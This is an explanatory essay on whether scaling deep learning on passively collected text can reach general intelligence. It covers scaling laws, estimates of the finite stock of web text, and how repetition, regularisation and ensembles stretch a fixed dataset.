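# Can Deep Learning Reach General Intelligence by Scaling on Passively Collected Data?

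## The argument that passive data sets a limit

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all current AI. Developers take a network of simple computing units in many layers and repeatedly adjust the strengths of the connections until the network does well on examples. The systems with the widest range of abilities, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, got most of that range from text that people had already written and put on the internet. This has worked well enough that some researchers expect more training of this kind to produce general intelligence. Others think it will fall short, because there is only so much text and some of what a generally intelligent system needs is not in it. They argue that at some point a system has to gather its own data by acting and seeing what happens.

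### How developers train a language model

Pretraining starts with a large body of text, split into tokens. A token is the unit a language model reads, either a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages roughly 0.8 of an English word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss, which is higher when the model predicts worse, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over many tokens. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is about 0.69, and if it gives a probability of one hundredth, the loss is about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its connection strengths, of which a large model has hundreds of billions) in the direction that would have lowered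 the loss. Developers also measure the loss on text they held back, to see whether the model has learned anything beyond its training text.

An epoch is one full pass over the training data. The essayist Gwern points out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI announced in 2020, trained for only about half an epoch, so OpenAI had more text than it used. GPT-3's training compute, the total amount of arithmetic in the run, was about 3 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP).

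A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else, so developers train it further. People rate its answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they like. Increasingly, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a coding problem or a proof, a program checks the result, and training reinforces whatever led to a pass. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, but says that most of what models know still comes from pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly says in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that pretraining creates the capabilities and the later stages elicit them.

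Passive data is data that people recorded without regard to what the learner knows or does, such as a web crawl. Interactive data comes from the learner's own actions, such as a model's attempt at a coding problem together with the test result. Here, "naive data scaling" means improving a model only by training larger networks on more passive data with the same method. No leading developer relies on that alone any more, but the argument about limits is easiest to judge by starting with this case.

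### What counts as general intelligence

Whether scaling can reach general intelligence depends partly on the definition. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) gives a relative definition, which compares models on a set of tasks, each with a pass mark. Model A is more general than model B if A passes more tasks and does at least as well as B on every task that B passes. If B passes 60 out of 100 tasks, a successor that passes 75 but does slightly worse on one of the original 60 does not count as more general.

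The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* (2026) reports that Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher, thinks the latest models keep improving at programming and mathematics while their language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. Hunt puts his confidence at only about 40 percent. If he is right about the declines, the newer models are not more general than the older ones in the sense of being better across different kinds of tasks, even if they are more useful.

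Jiang and his co-authors then define the goal as a system that keeps becoming more general, which they call an increasingly general intelligence. Forecasters tend to want a fixed threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, used a demanding one in its June 2026 survey, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

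If the goal is for a system to keep improving forever, the case against passive data is close to true by definition, because the system will eventually have learned everything in a fixed dataset. If the goal is a fixed threshold, the data might contain enough for a system to reach it before running out. The occupational threshold is demanding because it covers every occupation in its scope, so a single desk job whose skills nobody wrote down could keep a system from meeting it. However, it requires less physical ability. Transformer observes that language models have taken in the books about driving and still cannot drive a car. That gap matters if the definition covers everything people do, as it roughly does for Jiang and his co-authors, and probably matters much less if the definition excludes physical work.

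### The four premises

The argument against naive data scaling, set out in full, runs as follows.

1. Each further gain from naive data scaling needs ever more fresh data.
2. The stock of passive data that developers can feasibly obtain is finite and nearly static.
3. Reusing or rewriting that stock cannot supply what it lacks.
4. General intelligence requires some of what it lacks.

If all four hold, naive data scaling cannot reach general intelligence.

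The need for ever more data comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss from the size of a training run. Gwern used one that OpenAI fitted to the GPT-3 models, with C for training compute in petaflop/s-days (one of these is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP):

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times more compute lowers the loss by 28 percent, to about 1.24. Each further thousandfold increase lowers it by the same proportion, so steady proportional gains require exponentially more compute. They also require more data, because efficient training divides the extra compute between a larger model and more text. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, assumes an even split, under which a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text.

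Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wrote that piece as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP and about 100,000 times more data than seemed to be available. This estimate extrapolates a fitted curve very far, and the sceptic calls the curves "handwavy". Still, the gap was so large that a few doublings in data efficiency did not look like enough to close it.

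A count of tokens understates the room left for progress, because the quality of data can improve too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The gain from data came partly from wider scraping and partly from better extraction and filtering. The test was small, with about one thirty-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, and it relied on fairly easy benchmarks. Better filtering is also a change of method, so the result doesn't contradict the premise as worded. But "more data" has partly meant better data, and nobody has shown that filtering is about to stop improving.

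The size of the finite stock of data can be measured, at least roughly, but Jiang and colleagues don't need it to be small. They call the web's supply of data "effectively infinite" and still conclude that training on it falls short, because any finite dataset leaves out some facts about the world and any fixed one goes out of date. Their example is a virtual assistant that learned from a static collection of conversations and then falls behind as products, events and even language change. The argument therefore has two versions, one about the quantity of data and one about its content, and more data would not answer the second. But the second version depends much more on the last premise. Every human education is incomplete too, so the gaps in a dataset matter only if something indispensable is missing.

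Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months to sell training data, holds that existing datasets barely represent most economically important skills, according to The Decoder. He also argues that you can't tell from a record of someone doing a job well whether the alternatives would have turned out better or worse. Ho has an obvious commercial interest in this being true, but his point about alternatives doesn't depend on that interest.

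Patel's believer disputes the remaining premise, the one about reuse and rewriting. He does not deny the shortage of data, but he expects synthetic data (training data that models write) and self-play (models learning from their own attempts) to make up for it. Once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, training can reward that one success, and the success rate climbs. This may well be right, but it gives up naive data scaling, because a scored attempt is interactive data. If it works, it would get around the limit on passive data without showing that the limit never existed.

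### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern gave the best-known statement of the opposing view, the strong scaling hypothesis, in 2020. The hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks on diverse experience, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once.

Gwern explains how predicting text could lead to something like reasoning by describing what a model learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Random guessing gives a loss of 8. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers it to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3, and at about 2 the sentences start to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2, passages of a few sentences sound human. People score about 0.7 on the same task.

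On this account, a tiny drop in loss late in training can reflect a large gain in ability. By then the model has already learned the easy patterns, so further gains have to come from learning about consistency, cause and effect, and people's motives. For example, in a sentence where Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things, a model that always gets such pronouns right lowers its loss by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with guessing. Remembering ten sentences later that a character is dead lowers the loss by far less.

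A network could memorise instead, and early in training it does. In Gwern's example, a table of tens of thousands of sums may take no more room in a network than a general procedure for addition, so the table is easier to learn. But internet text contains too many sums for any table, and as the network sees more examples, the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them. This is why advocates of scaling care about how varied the data is as well as how much of it there is.

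There is some direct evidence that learning to predict text can produce a model of the world behind it. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board, and found that the network's internal activity represented the state of the board. It also describes a more recent study in which networks that predicted New York driving directions almost perfectly had an internal map full of nonsensical routes. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a good model of what lies behind the data, at least at the accuracy those networks reached.

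OpenAI has since published figures from much larger models. On a sample of its own internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, but he admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The figures fit the hypothesis, but outsiders cannot check them, and the later models were also trained heavily to reason step by step. Pachocki notes that such reasoning greatly improves ability without lowering this loss, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from better prediction alone.

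Patel's sceptic makes the more basic objection that a compact summary of what people know is a product of intelligence, and that having one is different from being able to make new ones. In his view, gradient descent did the summarising and the model merely holds the result. Whether that distinction matters in practice depends on what models can discover on their own.

Gwern, who advocates the scaling hypothesis, also worried that the stock of text is finite. Subtle things like logical reasoning might show up so faintly in ordinary writing that learning them "might require more text than exists". His version of the hypothesis also extended beyond passive text. He speculated about future systems that would add video and robotics data and put the pretrained network inside an agent practising thousands of tasks. So the scaling hypothesis could be true even if naive data scaling fails. The two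 sides mainly disagree about what existing text lacks. Gwern thinks that people's writing already contains their logic and their understanding of causes, and that a good enough predictor has to recover them.

### Three claims that people run together

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 that AI had reached "peak data" because "we have but one internet", as The Decoder reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers, argued in a 2025 essay that AI was entering an "era of experience", in which systems would learn mainly from their own interactions.

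News coverage tends to describe all of this as "AI is hitting a wall". That phrase conflates at least three claims: that pretraining alone has a limit, that deep learning has a limit, and that progress will slow.

These researchers all hold some form of the view that pretraining alone has a ceiling. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that developers did not have to decide which data to use for pretraining, because the answer was "everything", but that they do have to decide for reinforcement learning. These researchers have not given up on deep learning. LeCun's start-up is working on neural networks that predict the consequences of actions, and Silver raised over $1 billion in 2026 for a company built around reinforcement learning.

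Doubts about the current architecture are easily mistaken for doubts about deep learning itself. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats a 2026 remark by OpenAI's chief executive as a retreat. Altman had said he would bet on a new architecture as big an improvement as transformers, the current standard design, were over the earlier LSTM networks. Transformers and LSTMs are both deep learning, so the remark is evidence that he expects a better design, but not that he thinks neural networks are the wrong tool. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist quoted by the publication Transformer, comes closer to that view. He compares a language model to a net that has small holes however densely it is woven, and wants to combine language models with symbolic procedures.

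A graph from OpenAI suggests that models can keep improving even when pretraining stalls. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the models improved, almost entirely through reasoning and other training after pretraining. The loss began to fall again from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes the recent drop mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, which doesn't settle how much new data it used. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens during this period, which can shift the loss on its own, but thezvi doubts that this explains the graph. If Ord is right, the loss may not have been flat, and the graph is weaker evidence about whether pretraining has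 a ceiling and whether such a ceiling slows progress.

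## How much human data exists and how fast training uses it

The formula that OpenAI fitted to GPT-3 predicts loss from compute alone, so it can't tell us how much of a gain depends on fresh text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the two. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted this law to the results:

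L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because it can't predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People call this equation the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test it.

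If a developer keeps D fixed and makes the network ever larger, the size term approaches zero, but the loss never falls below E + B/D^β. So under this law, the first premise is right. Bigger networks help for a while, but past some point only more text can lower the loss much further.

### Why more compute calls for more text

Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute budget is C ≈ 6ND, and every extra parameter leaves less compute for text. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the law and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. That happens when

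αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model 1 percent larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1 percent more text. Combining the condition with the budget gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. Both N and D then grow roughly as the square root of compute, which gives Patel's even split.

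In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in three ways how the optimal amount of training data grows with compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. The exponent was 0.27 in the scaling law that the field had relied on since 2020. A thousandfold increase in compute requires about 32 times as much text with an exponent of one half, compared with about 6.5 times under the old exponent, so the new estimates made the supply of text a much more pressing problem than it had seemed.

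DeepMind tested the result by comparing two models trained with the same compute. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. Twenty tokens per parameter has since been the usual rule of thumb for compute-optimal training.

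Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The best-known estimate of the usable stock of public text is roughly 300 trillion tokens. With the published constants, increasing the training data from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens reduces the data term from about 0.08 to about 0.04.

Those constants are wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the law. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and that rounding β down to 0.28 had made the fit worse. Their values are E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones imply about 20, in line with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

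With the corrected constants, the same twentyfold increase in text lowers the data term from about 0.03 to about 0.01. If the model also grows to stay compute-optimal, the total loss falls from roughly 1.88 to 1.84, and the second run takes 400 times as much compute as the first. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, because 300 trillion tokens is 600 times as many as any model in the fit was trained on, and the standard error on B is more than half of B.

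### What a lower loss means for ability

Even a fall of 0.02 to 0.05 could matter a great deal if Gwern is right about what the last small gains consist of.

Models with lower loss tend to do better on tests. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained small models on 200 million tokens and found that those with lower loss also did better on three sets of easy science and common-sense questions. But you can't tell from the loss which abilities improve, because even a valuable skill barely affects it if that skill rarely shows up in writing.

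Chinchilla, for example, predicted every part of a large test collection better than Gopher did, yet it did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Under the strict definition from Jiang and his co-authors, Chinchilla might not count as the more general model, depending on where the pass marks are set. The differences on those four subjects may just be noise, since both models scored below 45 percent on all of them and guessing gives 25 percent.

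### Overtraining

The 20-to-1 rule minimises the cost of training but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users will often prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because it is cheaper to run. Training above the compute-optimal ratio is called overtraining. GPT-3 was below that ratio, with only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey. The largest Llama 3 model at its 2024 launch had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 per parameter. Kim and colleagues say cheap models are now trained on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter.

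For the same compute, raising the ratio of training tokens to parameters fivefold takes about 2.2 times as much text (the square root of five). *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) uses the same kind of law to derive that models with a constant degree of overtraining improve with compute at the same exponent, but from a worse starting point. A constant degree of overtraining therefore makes text run out sooner, but doesn't make demand for it grow faster.

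### Where the figure of 300 trillion tokens comes from

The standard estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), written at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The paper puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the number of pages in Google's index. They picked 100 words whose frequency on the web they could estimate from a sample, then used the number of results Google reported for each word to calculate the size of the index. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. After accounting for the uncertainty in these figures, they estimated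 that the index contains 510 trillion tokens of raw text, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of that to four times as much.

Much of that text is junk or duplicated. Based on filtering experiments, they estimated that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance. They then multiplied what was left by three to five, because training a model on the same text more than once can be useful.

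Middle values at each step give about 100 trillion tokens of usable text, or about 400 trillion after allowing for repetition, which is reasonably close to the headline estimate of 300 trillion. So the 300 trillion is mostly the same text counted several times. Dividing it by three to five to remove the repetition leaves only 60 to 100 trillion tokens that people wrote and that are worth training on.

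As a check, they estimated the supply from the number of internet users and how much each one writes. They treat the result, 3,100 trillion tokens, as an upper bound because it includes private and closed platforms.

They estimated demand by averaging two projections. One extended the historical growth in training datasets, about 2.4-fold a year, from a 2024 level of around 10 trillion tokens. The other projected compute and applied the 20-to-1 rule. In their median estimate, demand meets supply in 2028 (80 percent interval 2026 to 2032), with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The date moves to 2027 if developers overtrain fivefold and to 2025 if they overtrain a hundredfold.

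An earlier version of the paper, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that good training data was about half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, which gave only about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could beat curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that repeating data did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. Both increases came from using more of the text that already existed. This could happen again, so the updated forecast is best read as assuming current methods.

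### Growth in text and growth in compute

Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 3% a year and pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a similar figure for compute, 4.4-fold a year since 2010. By the square-root rule, if compute grows fourfold a year, demand for text doubles every year. At these rates, demand would grow about a thousandfold over ten years, while web text would grow by about a third.

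The growth of the web is harder to estimate than the growth of compute. Google's index has hardly changed in size over a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear. Estimates of the share of links that break each year range from 2 to 16 percent. Villalobos and colleagues allow for growth of 0 to 10 percent a year. Even 10 percent is tiny compared with a doubling, so public text can fairly be called "nearly static".

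When demand doubles every year, a stock ten times larger lasts only about 3.3 years longer. Pablo Villalobos told Nature in December 2024 that a tenfold increase would allow around three more years of scaling. The forecast date for running out of data is therefore much less uncertain than the size of the stock, provided that compute keeps growing at this rate and developers keep using it to train on larger datasets.

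### How the forecast looks in 2026

The forecast period has begun, and the *AI Index Report 2026* still repeats the forecast, according to the website Data Stewards. Some developers disclose how much text they use. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained both of its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder reports 33 trillion for the larger one, V4-Pro. Their predecessor, V3, used 14.8 trillion, according to the data vendor Kili Technology. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, reports 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 percent of them from a collection that the chipmaker NVIDIA had already released.

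If training datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached about 58 trillion by now. These models used far less, and none is close to the 300 trillion projected for the largest runs in 2025 under hundredfold overtraining. But OpenAI and Google have not disclosed dataset sizes for several of their main models, so outsiders can't check the forecast against the models that matter most to it.

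I don't think the disclosed numbers show that there is plenty of text left, though.

DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the effective stock, but they equal a third to a half of the 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text. DeepSeek describes its sources only as public internet and licensed data, so it is unclear how much of the 33 trillion is distinct.

V4-Pro also reached that amount with fairly modest compute. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token, so training took about 10^25 FLOP. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a run of that size would use about 6 trillion tokens. The rule comes from networks that use all their parameters for every token, so it may not apply here, but developers are clearly willing to use far more text than it recommends.

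Token counts also depend somewhat on the tokeniser. Motif's tokens can span several words, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other tokenisers in its comparison. Some new web text is machine-generated (DeepSeek filtered out automatically generated pages), so growth in the number of pages may overstate growth in what people write.

### What the estimate leaves out

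The second premise is about data that developers can feasibly obtain, so it depends heavily on what counts as feasible. Villalobos and colleagues made rough estimates of several reserves outside the indexed web. The figures below are sizes before any filtering, so the right comparison is with the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text.

| Reserve | Approximate size in tokens or their equivalent |
|---|---|
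| Closed platforms such as Facebook | 760 trillion |
| Instant messages | over 1,000 trillion |
| Email | 625 trillion |
| Images | 300 trillion |
| Video | 1,350 trillion |
| Astronomy and genomics | 1,000,000 trillion |

Using the closed platforms and messages would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but in practice the gain would probably be smaller. People wrote their messages without expecting anyone to train on them, and the quality is probably lower than that of web pages. Nature reports that several social media firms train on what their own users produce, but rival companies hold different parts of the stock, so no single developer could easily use all of it in one training run.

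Some public text is also becoming harder to get. Nature describes an audit by Shayne Longpre and his colleagues of the best and most-used web sources in three common datasets. The share of tokens from these sources that site owners had closed to crawlers rose from under 3 percent in 2023 to between 20 and 33 percent in 2024. If a third of the whole stock of text became unavailable, demand that doubles every year would reach the limit only about seven months sooner. The loss is worse than that suggests, because the sites closing first include much of the best writing. But older crawls presumably still contain a lot of what those sites published before they closed.

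Hiring people to write more would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

In *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for using private data, rejects the idea of a shortage. It estimates that AI has used less than 0.01 percent of all data and that more than 180 zettabytes remain. But a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes, and even the 3,100 trillion tokens in Epoch's upper bound would take up only about one part in 15 million of that total, so nearly all of it must be something other than text that people wrote. OpenMined's better argument is that specific records, such as those of hospitals and laboratories, could teach a model things that no public page contains. It also counts the 2.5 billion prompts that people send to ChatGPT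 every day, but prompts that correct or follow up on an answer are interactive data, so using them goes beyond naive data scaling.

Scientific data is by far the largest entry in the table, but it is noisy and repetitive. Nobody has shown that training on star surveys or genomes makes a language model more capable in general, and Villalobos told Nature that he was "not very hopeful" about it.

Video is the hardest reserve to dismiss. Villalobos and colleagues reach the estimate in the table by counting each second of video as 30 tokens, multiplying by ten years of YouTube uploads, and scaling up based on YouTube's share of internet traffic. Their listed inputs multiply out to about 4,000 trillion tokens, three times their total, but if demand keeps doubling, the difference would add less than two years of supply.

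The rate used to convert visual data into tokens matters much more. Yann LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from 10^13 tokens of text. At the rate Villalobos and colleagues use, 30 tokens per second, a child awake twelve hours a day has seen the equivalent of only about 2 billion tokens by that age, thousands of times less than the model. LeCun counts the raw volume of the signal, while Villalobos and colleagues try to count the useful information in it. Their results differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and neither method measures how much a model would learn from the data.

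People can also record video far faster than they can write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all the image sensors manufactured in 2020 recorded continuously, they would produce about a thousand times the existing stock of online video in a year. Those recordings would still be passive data, so the second premise, though well supported for text, is much weaker for passive data in general. Defending it would require showing that more hours of recording add little that a model doesn't already have.

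## How far a fixed stock can be stretched

Even if video eventually eases the shortage, developers who want more from text will mostly have to get it from text they already have. They can train on it several times, change the training method so that a model learns more from each pass, or have a model rewrite it. According to the third premise, none of these methods can supply what the stock lacks. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already assumes some reuse, which Villalobos and colleagues say raised it by a factor of two to five.

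### Repeating the same text

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) supplied the evidence for that multiplier. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion different tokens. On 19 language tasks, four epochs on a quarter of the text worked about as well as one epoch on all of it.

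Their formula starts from the assumption that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the previous one, because the model has already learned part of what is there. Let U be the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and δ the share of its value that the text loses with each repetition. The whole run is then worth

D' = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

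fresh tokens. However large R becomes, this sum never exceeds U + U(1 − δ)/δ. Writing R∗ for (1 − δ)/δ and approximating the powers with an exponential gives the version that they fitted:

D' = U + U·R∗·(1 − e^(−R/R∗))

This effective amount of data, D', replaces D in the Chinchilla law. The fit gave R∗ = 15.39, so each repetition is worth about 6 percent less than the one before, and D' cannot exceed U(1 + R∗), or about 16.4 times the amount of distinct text.

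| Epochs | Effective data | Value of one more repeated token, relative to a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 U | 82% |
| 16 | 10.6 U | 38% |
| 64 | 16.1 U | 2% |
| No limit | 16.4 U | 0% |

Training for 64 epochs instead of 16 takes four times as much compute but increases the effective data by only about half. A chart in the journal version of the paper (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025) labels repetition worthless at 40 epochs, but under the formula a repeated token is still worth about 8 percent as much as a fresh one at that point.

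With 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, the ceiling is roughly 1,000 to 1,600 trillion tokens. That is much more than 300 trillion, but when demand doubles every year, a factor of 16.4 covers only about four years of growth. The multiplier in the forecast already accounts for one or two of those years.

The experiments also show that a model can learn much more from a dataset than it does in a single pass. With only 100 million distinct tokens, Muennighoff and his co-authors more than halved the loss by training much larger models for many epochs, using about 7,000 times the compute. They also found that Python code could make up half of the training data without hurting performance on the language tasks. Adding code therefore doubles the supply of data, but only for a developer who had been training on prose alone.

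### When repetition starts to hurt

A model that sees the same text too often can overfit, meaning that it starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. The formula doesn't account for this, so under it more epochs can never make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting but left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit, and expected that suitable changes to training could prevent the problem.

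Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into the law itself. Their simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, with every repeated token counted as new. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repetitions and with the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens, because larger networks can memorise small datasets more easily. P is a constant fitted to the results. A fuller version has four fitted constants and raises R to a power of about 1.7, so each repetition does more harm than the one before.

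The models ranged from 15 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens for up to 16 epochs. The largest settings used only one epoch, and the runs with repetition stopped at 500 million parameters and 800 million tokens. In those runs, the fuller law accounts for 99 percent of the variation in loss, the simplest version for 95 percent, and the effective-data formula for 58 percent.

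For a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million distinct tokens, the constants of the fuller law imply that the shortage of data adds 1.41 to the loss after one epoch. The data term and the penalty together add 0.81 after four epochs, 0.71 after eight and 0.91 after sixteen. The best place to stop is therefore around eight epochs, and continuing to sixteen would use twice the compute and produce a worse model.

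A law that fits past runs well can still lead to poor choices for new ones, so Lovelace and his co-authors tested those choices too. For three combinations of data and compute, they used each law to calculate the best model size and number of epochs, then trained those models. The table gives each model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss), where lower is better.

| Distinct tokens and compute | Chinchilla law | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
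|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 FLOP | 25.31 (280M parameters, 12 epochs) | 23.91 (500M, 7 epochs) | 22.90 (700M, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million, 10^19 FLOP | 18.95 (390M, 8 epochs) | 18.65 (550M, 6 epochs) | 18.48 (700M, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 FLOP | 20.44 (700M, 10 epochs) | 19.34 (950M, 7 epochs) | 17.73 (2.2B, 3 epochs) |

Doubling the compute on the same 500 million tokens made the models worse under either of the older laws. The new law's choices also did best on average across 19 language tasks. The differences all go the same way, though only three settings were tested.

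The new advice is to use spare compute to train larger models, whereas Muennighoff and his co-authors favoured more epochs. Lovelace and his co-authors attribute the disagreement to the older fit, which took its basic constants from DeepMind's runs. When they refitted those constants to Muennighoff's single-pass runs, larger models were the better use of spare compute under the older formula too.

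R∗ also varies a lot with the training setup. Refitting the effective-data formula gives 7.8 on the new runs with standard settings, 14.0 on those with stronger weight decay, and 23.8 on Muennighoff's runs of up to 64 epochs. The supposed ceiling on repeated data therefore ranges from about 9 to 25 times the amount of distinct text.

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a connection stays strong only if the data keeps reinforcing it. This makes it harder for a network to store one-off details. In the same experiments, weight decay ten times the usual strength cut the overfitting constant P by about 70 percent.

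### Heavier regularisation and ensembles

Weight decay is a form of regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage memorising. Kim and colleagues tested how much such techniques could help if compute were unlimited but the data were limited to 200 million tokens of web text. For their baseline, they repeated the text and enlarged the model, keeping weight decay at the usual 0.1 and carefully tuning the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). The best loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

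They then tuned the weight decay as well. The largest models did best at 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With that change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, up to 140 times the size that the 20-to-1 rule would suggest for so little text. The results at four model sizes fit the curve

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. According to this curve, even an infinitely large model trained this way would not get below 3.43.

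Kim and his co-authors achieved a lower loss with an ensemble. They trained several models of the same size, each with a different random starting point and order of data, and averaged their predictions. For models with 300 million parameters, they estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as the number of models grew, or 3.27 if each model trained for more epochs with less weight decay. This overfits each model more than would be ideal on its own, but the models probably learn different features of the text, which averaging combines. They estimated a loss of 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

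Extrapolating to infinitely many models, and then to infinitely large ones, gives a loss of 3.17, which the baseline recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach. The best ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the baseline recipe with 3.75 times as much data. Stronger regularisation without an ensemble was equivalent to about twice as much data.

Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but a single model can retain most of the gain. The team had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model reached a loss of 3.36 and kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

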